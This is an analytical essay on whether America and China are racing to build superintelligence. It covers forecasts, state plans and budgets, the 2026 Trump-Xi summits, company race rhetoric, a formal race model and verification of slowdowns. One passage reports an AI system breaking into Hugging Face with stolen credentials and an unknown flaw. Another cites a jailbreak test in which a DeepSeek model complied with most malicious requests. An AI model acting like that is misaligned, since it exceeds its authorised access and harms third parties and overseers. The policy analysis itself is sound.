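In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much the date matters. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, the country with the first superhuman AI researcher might gain much less than Aschenbrenner expects.

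In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can only handle much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between its performance and the forecasts grew between June and October. Real research is messier than a test with a clear answer. This is a good reason to doubt exact dates, but METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace doesn't depend on extrapolating task lengths.

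Older surveys gave much later dates. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) cited one in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that work like their own would be automated by 2060. That survey predates the breakthroughs of 2026 and is now a poor guide, but Kannegieter's main point still applies: a government that expects a decade's delay has much less reason to take desperate measures.

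### How far anyone can check these forecasts

Researchers can check the forecasts' inputs every few months by comparing chip shares, the largest project's compute and the gap between released models with what the forecasters expected. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in September 2025 that events were only about a month behind the scenario.

The speed-up of research is much harder to measure. In one assessment discussed on Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project found only 17 per cent of the speed-up it had predicted by that point. After METR's investigation, the project concluded that the speed-up was five months ahead of schedule. Such a large reversal is probably due as much to better access to Anthropic's data as to a real change in speed.

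Surveys of AI researchers have usually covered when advanced AI will arrive, not where. Kokotajlo once asked roughly 100 people, about 40 of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026). But this was a show of hands at a talk, and the question was about a company's lead over all its rivals, including American ones.

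The organisers of a forecasting market on which country will reach superintelligence first would have to define superintelligence and decide how to settle bets if the winner kept it secret. Traders might also doubt that their winnings would be worth much afterwards. Markets on nearer events, such as whether a Chinese model will lead the Epoch Capabilities Index by a given date, would be more useful. They could show whether China was catching up, but a country could lead the public index while its rival had a better, unreleased model.

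## Public documents and conduct: are the two governments racing?

Forecasts that America and China will reach superintelligence at nearly the same time assume that both countries are trying to build it as soon as they can. A government with that aim would give its best AI lab first claim on money, chips and electricity. One that wanted AI mainly for its economy or armed forces would spread it through factories and weapons, and might accept models a few months behind the best. People call both a race, so some disputes about China's intentions are about what "race" means.

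Speeches are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because leaders can say almost anything in them and are often addressing a foreign audience. Published plans are better evidence, particularly in China, where local officials use them to decide what to fund. Budgets and purchases are better still, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another, but both countries keep part of their military spending secret.

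### China's plans and its leaders' statements

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It wanted a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by then, about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates, and called for AI in military command and equipment. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan.

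The AI+ programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025, is mostly about adoption. Its main target is for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan 2026). He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. The latest five-year plan gives priority to "embodied AI", which controls robots and other machines.

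Statements by China's leaders mostly fit this reading. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Two years earlier, however, the Politburo had told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said AGI interested some people in China but did not drive party policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. That is one unnamed person's view, but it is consistent with the published plans.

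### What Chinese companies say and what the military buys

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in September 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Chan acknowledges this but argues that the industry as a whole is more concerned with efficiency, adoption and robots.

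Alibaba's budget is modest for such an aim. It plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Alibaba's smaller budget may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of ambition, since a company that can't get enough chips has less to spend money on.

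China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), expects future wars to be "intelligentised", with AI speeding up decisions and controlling more weapons. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020 and found that it was buying AI largely for drones and other autonomous vehicles, as well as for intelligence analysis and logistics. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a combat-support vehicle that ran on them.

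Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the PLA wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Models some months behind the frontier could do many of these jobs. The purchases are therefore good evidence that China is preparing to fight with AI, but poor evidence that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Public tenders also leave out the most secret programmes.

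### Would Beijing race later, or in secret?

Chan says China emphasizes adoption because Beijing prefers it and because Chinese labs lack the chips and capital to do much else. If only the second reason mattered, China might start racing as soon as it had enough chips. Chan also says America would have the decisive advantage if the competition were only about compute and reaching AGI first. Beijing therefore has reason to compete on other terms whether or not it believes in superintelligence.

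China's treatment of American chips reveals more about whether it is racing than its plans do. Beijing had already discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, and in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" from China for the stronger H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would probably have bought every chip it could.

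Other explanations are possible. Bessent was defending an administration that had allowed the sales, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China. Beijing may also fear that Washington will cut off supplies again. Chinese companies still smuggle and rent American chips on a large scale, so they seem to be in more of a hurry than their government.

Chan does compare one Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, the effort to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American controls, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that China can't buy, though commercial use is probably still years away. A government would do this whether it wanted a secure supply of chips for its phones and factories or intended to race for superintelligence in the 2030s.

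Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and then make an all-out effort. Many advocates of racing go further and say that China would race whatever America did, so American restraint would achieve nothing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* disputes this. It argues that for most of its history, talk of an AI race was at best ambiguous between a contest for world domination and ordinary economic competition, so Chinese efforts to keep up in AI don't establish that Beijing wants to dominate the world. But China's past plans are a poor guide to how it would react to clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 could persuade Beijing to change course before it publishes a new plan.

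China may already have a secret project. The lack of public evidence counts against this more strongly if foreigners would easily notice one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project exists, and a 70 per cent chance that observers would have detected it if it did. Finding no sign of it should lower their estimate to about 7 per cent. If the chance of detection were only 30 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 15 per cent. A small research group is easy to hide, but a project large enough to compete with the leading American labs would be harder to hide, because it would need a large share of China's scarce chips and Chinese companies would notice the loss.

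### From the "Manhattan Project" proposal to the Super Intelligence Force

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for AI in defence procurement. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but critics noted that the commission's long report offered little evidence for this. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which has large defence contracts.

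The Trump administration adopted the language of a race but not the proposal. It titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the plan called for removing barriers to innovation. According to the plan's introduction, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could win that contest through exports and adoption, without building superintelligence. The closest the government has publicly come to a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that Trump compared to it in November 2025, but the programme's purpose is to apply AI to science and national security.

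In June 2026 Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to the wording of the geopolitical argument, but its orders are more ordinary. Officials must give soldiers and spies quick access to the best commercial models, plan secure data centres and help companies resist distillation. The published memorandum mentions neither China nor superintelligence, but it is not the whole policy, because Trump also ordered a classified annex.

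Three days earlier he had set up a voluntary scheme for assessing the hacking abilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the two directives together as a move towards caution after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force of officials, not a research laboratory, and the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* points out. The force is therefore not the project that the commission wanted, although its name suggests that it is. Its chairman, the national intelligence director Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government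 should do. Its reported charter covers threats to banks, power and water supplies, and the question of whether the law should require AI labs to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Trump said the force would ensure that America continues to lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But the force's known tasks resemble a regulatory review more than a crash programme. Two Democratic members of Congress complained that it might not provide even the protection that a regulatory review would.

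Budgets also suggest that companies, more than the government, are doing the racing. The figures come from Segal, Transformer and Chan.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| US government, AI research outside defence, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion |
| Pentagon, AI budget request, 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | Over $109 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned for 2026 | $650 billion |
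| Alibaba, AI investment planned over three years | Over $53 billion |
| China's national venture capital guidance fund | $138 billion |

The Chinese fund is planned to last 20 years, which works out to about $7 billion a year, and robotics is only one of the technologies it supports. It is therefore smaller than it looks beside the American government's figures. Neither government publishes a budget line for superintelligence. The American government can leave the spending to companies, so its small research budget doesn't mean the country is holding back. Washington helps mainly by removing obstacles, restricting exports and buying the finished models.

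### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi have also been negotiating about AI. After their summit in Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Both governments announced "strategic stability" at the summit, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by the phrase, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

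Xi spent three days in Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Trump told reporters that he would rather not open up American AI to China while America was ahead. Days later he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the talks to fear in Washington that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

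Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he instead announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

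VOA reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That statement is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. By comparison, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

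Bessent treated the competition as a separate matter and said that America "must stay ahead". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" and repeated in the same press conference that whoever wins in AI wins. Frudd also reports that the Pentagon had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Governments can cooperate on safety while they compete, as Washington and Moscow did when they installed a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. The summits are evidence that both governments fear accidents and misunderstandings, but a racing government could have signed everything the summits produced. An offer to let foreign inspectors into data centres would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

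### How companies have used the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. He and three co-authors have since traced how technology companies used the idea of a race to win support for various policies, and one of the co-authors describes their findings in Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war".

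Other companies used China to argue about regulation. In submissions for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes both as examples of a wider argument that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it. Supporters of the ban had warned that America would otherwise lose to China.

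Appeals to competition with China seem to persuade policymakers. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has said policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the idea of an arms race helps American AI companies look too strategically important to be allowed to fail.

Companies cite the race to defend policies that partly conflict. Anthropic wants chip controls to preserve the American lead, while Nvidia wants to sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. Companies also want fewer safety rules and more defence contracts, and neither demand depends on who is right about chips. A government that believes there is a race must still choose among these policies, and that choice depends on narrower facts, such as how many chips Huawei can make.

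Policies that assume a race can help create one. Chan says that American restrictions during Trump's first term and under Biden caused Beijing to put chip self-sufficiency first. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe a similar cycle in the response to DeepSeek, which trained its R1 model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Officials in Washington treated the model's success as a reason to tighten controls, while Xinhua treated it as proof that the controls had failed and that China should innovate on its own.

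### Can an interested party be right?

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Transformer, which is critical of the companies, accepts that some advocates of the race are sincere. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing Situational Awareness, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have promoted the race because he stood to gain from it, but he may equally have invested because he believed his argument. Investing based on a prediction suggests that the investor believes it, though the prediction may still be wrong.

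A speaker's motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim, as with the distillation charges, and much less when they can, as with chip counts. Some claims look weak once checked. Wang, for example, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than America on AI. He may have meant government spending alone, but private investment in AI is much higher in America than in China.

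The critics have interests and connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported several of the organisations that its article describes as shaping Biden's policy on China. Even if companies have exaggerated China's interest in superintelligence, a Chinese lead could still be harmful, because a government can gain a dangerous technology while pursuing something else.

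### A divided outcome

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, expects neither country to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), he forecasts an "asymmetric" division of power. American companies would keep the lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre had earlier distinguished at least five races, including those to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organisations, so a country could lead in one and trail in another.

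There is already some evidence of this division. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But American companies earn far more from their models.

Some American hawks think China's share of such a division would be very valuable. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, argues that countries that build on Chinese AI may come to depend on Chinese cloud services, payment systems and technical standards, which would give Beijing lasting political leverage. Downloads are weak evidence of such dependence, because anyone with an open-weight model can keep running it without China's permission. Chinese cloud services would give Beijing more control, but Chinese companies would need more chips to supply them on a large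 scale.

Kahl thought Trump's decision to allow H200 sales made a divided outcome more likely. This part of his reasoning has weakened because so few of the chips have been delivered, although China's strengths in robots and cheap models don't depend on those sales. His forecast also assumes that an advantage in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others. An intelligence explosion could change that, because a country with far better AI researchers could use them to design cheaper models and better robots as well.

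## Does an American lead make AI development safer?

Supporters of the geopolitical case argue that the rest of the world, as well as America, would be better off if America reached superintelligence first. They give two reasons. A country well ahead of its rivals has room to slow down for safety, and a democracy is less likely to use AI to make repression permanent. The first reason supports any large lead, including a Chinese one, so only the second favours an American lead in particular.

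### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to bring new technical problems, because AI systems will become too capable for people to check their work. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that the leader might have to pause for six months during the explosion, or move a large share of its compute to alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably do what its developers intend. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but he thinks one with a two-month lead would race on with no margin for safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more generally that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe, even if AI does most of the safety research.

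The American lead is about seven months, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of it. Labs that instead gave half their chips to alignment research would lose a little over three months, assuming effective compute grows 13-fold a year. But this estimate uses past trends to convert compute into time, and three months could matter far more in an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about today's companies and governments. It says that when Chinese labs are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. It also considers Chinese labs less careful. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards,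 compared with 8 per cent for American models.

These figures are good evidence that American labs do more to stop customers from misusing their models, but weaker evidence that the labs could control a superintelligence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several accidents at American companies in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. American labs may have these accidents on record because their models are stronger and they disclose more, but the accidents are still a reason for caution.

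### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition affects safety. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

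Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gambles whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ / e

The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that limit is 0.3, and the chance of disaster at that level is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance to 40 per cent. The model therefore equally supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead improves safety and the critics' view that better relations do. A policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged, which is a reason to consider how China reacts to export controls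 as well as how many chips they stop.

The table gives the average chance of disaster across all possible levels of skill, with *µ* set at 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

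More teams make a disaster more likely in all these cases. So does knowledge of the teams' skill, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, but it concerns only skill, so it doesn't count against inspections that would reveal how careful the teams are. The risk also depends on how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Doubling the range of skill makes precautions matter less to who wins, and lowers the risk for two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 from 67 to 42 per cent.

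The model assumes that every team dislikes every other equally, that nobody copies or steals, and that the teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator, and pointed out that developers need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might think this way, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations but not for predicting the real risk.

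### The case against racing

Supporters of racing often see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a payoff table for this dilemma and change two of its values. They lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the danger to everyone, and the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

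| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |

With the new values, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. But it still does better by racing if its rival races, so a government unsure about its rival loses nothing by racing. The case for restraint therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose China would certainly race if America did. Racing is then worth 1 to America, while holding back is worth 3 times the chance that China also holds back. Holding back is the better choice if that chance is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their values means much, so this threshold is just an illustration. China's published plans suggest that it isn't yet racing for superintelligence, which supports their case, although nobody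 knows what it would do if an intelligence explosion began.

Rapid AI development is dangerous in itself. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Testing for dangerous behaviour achieves little if the developer won't stop when a model fails. Alignment solves only part of the problem. An obedient superintelligence could still serve a tyrant, and people might gradually hand over so many decisions to obedient AI that they lose control anyway.

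Supporters reply that safety researchers need advanced AI, both to study and to help with their research, so slower development would slow safety research too. This is a fair argument against stopping early, but a weaker one against slowing down once the advanced systems exist, since researchers would then have longer to use them.

Rendall and colleagues add that America might lose the race. On current forecasts this is unlikely in the next few years, but a race could provoke China into starting a national project, which would make an American loss more likely. They also worry that the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 41 per cent.

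Whether an American lead makes AI development safer depends largely on how America gets it. If America gets ahead by developing AI faster, it uses up the time that the lead was supposed to provide. Keeping chips and model weights out of China lengthens the lead without hurrying American researchers, though it may make China more hostile. Dropping safety rules is the weakest way to gain a lead. Abiri argues that technical advantages disappear within months, so it makes no sense to give up lasting protections for them. His evidence, a shrinking percentage gap between American and Chinese models, is a poor measure of the lead, but a lead of about seven months is short enough for his argument to hold.

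### Verification and broken promises

Critics of an AI race think the United States and China can cooperate because neither would benefit if the other lost control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could share AI safety methods with China in the same way, without inspections or a treaty. But some methods would also make Chinese AI more useful, so the United States would have to choose which to share.

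An agreement to limit development requires much more trust. Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could not have overturned the balance. He compares limits on superintelligence to abolishing nuclear weapons, where a small secret programme could give one side a decisive advantage. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, according to Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*. The company said it would slow down or stop if other leading labs verifiably did the same. But a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheated would take the lead. Governments took decades to develop trusted missile inspections, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

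Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that an agreement can include inspections and heavy penalties such as economic sanctions, so neither side has to rely on the other's good intentions. They concede that few people have worked out how to enforce one. Rendall and colleagues also accept that inspections might not work, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a country evading a limit would need a ninth as many chips after two years and less than a two-hundredth as many after five.

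The supporters' objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a slowdown of a year or two while dangerous training runs still need huge data centres. The AI Futures Project's plan for a joint American and Chinese pause would last a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* calls the plan's methods for catching cheats far-fetched and compares the plan to a fairy tale. A lead would make such a pause safer for America, since China would have to cheat for months to draw level. But it would make the pause less attractive to China, which would have to accept staying behind and trust America not to use its advantage.

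### Whether America would spend its lead

In September 2026 Trump told reporters that America was ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a lead that long would allow America to slow down, but Trump described calls for a slowdown as attempts to stop American progress. The argument that a lead makes AI safer depends on the government being willing to give up some of that lead, and Trump has said he isn't.

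People at AI companies have been more willing to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI. But no lab felt able to slow down alone. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI's progress, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

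On 30 November Anthropic went further and announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January, in the initial training of its next model to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called this delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but its smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time. Its competitors are also still working, so the delay will probably postpone dangerous AI capabilities by less than six weeks.

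Outsiders also can't confirm that the delay is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original schedule and that the company kept releasing products. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them could have legal consequences. The post also reports a bigger sacrifice. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. This suggests that a company will sometimes accept a real loss, although it can still use the model for its own research while the release is delayed.

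Competition among American companies keeps any one of them from using the national lead to slow down for safety. A company can give up only its own lead over its nearest competitor. If that lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up half of it, while America's lead over China hardly changes because companies such as OpenAI and Google keep developing AI. The race model gives a similar result. If the leader has an American rival two months behind and a Chinese rival eight months behind, the American rival limits the leader's safety more, unless it minds losing less than a quarter as much as the Chinese rival does.

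The US could use its lead for safety only if all the leading American companies slowed down together. Amodei thinks only a law could ensure this, and wants every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down.

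A joint slowdown needn't eliminate the lead, because China partly follows American research. In the earlier example of copying, China stays six months behind. If America slowed its research by 30 per cent, the gap would shrink to about four months. China would overtake America only if American research became slower than China's own.

### Authoritarian and American control

There is strong evidence that the Chinese government uses digital surveillance for repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app flagged people for officers to investigate because of behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of these groups may amount to crimes against humanity. China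 describes its policies there as a response to terrorism.

The system in Xinjiang still needed many police officers and informants. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough, and says Chinese exports of these technologies have already helped other autocrats suppress dissent. Anthropic benefits from this argument, but independent investigators support its account of Xinjiang. Its prediction about frontier AI is also plausible, because AI is good at sorting through recordings and messages.

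American governments have also abused surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a court ruled the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. That outcome supports Aschenbrenner's case for democracy, which relies on its ability to correct mistakes, but the correction took years and an intelligence explosion might allow only months.

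Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States. If AI can free the Chinese Communist Party from its dependence on people who might refuse orders, it could do the same for an American president or the head of an AI company. Elections, courts and a free press still give America a much better starting point than China, but these checks work only if the people who command the AI respect them. Racing could weaken them, because it encourages secrecy and puts more power in one project. People in other countries also have no vote on how America uses its lead.

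Whether the difference between the two systems justifies a race depends on how much racing changes each side's chance of winning. Suppose that racing would raise America's chance from 70 to 85 per cent, and that permanent tyranny is 40 percentage points more likely if China wins. Racing would then reduce the chance of permanent tyranny by 6 percentage points. If losing control of AI would be equally bad, racing is worthwhile only if it raises that risk by less than 6 points, and the limit is lower for anyone who considers human extinction worse than tyranny. Better protection of model weights could also raise America's chance of winning, with much less added danger.
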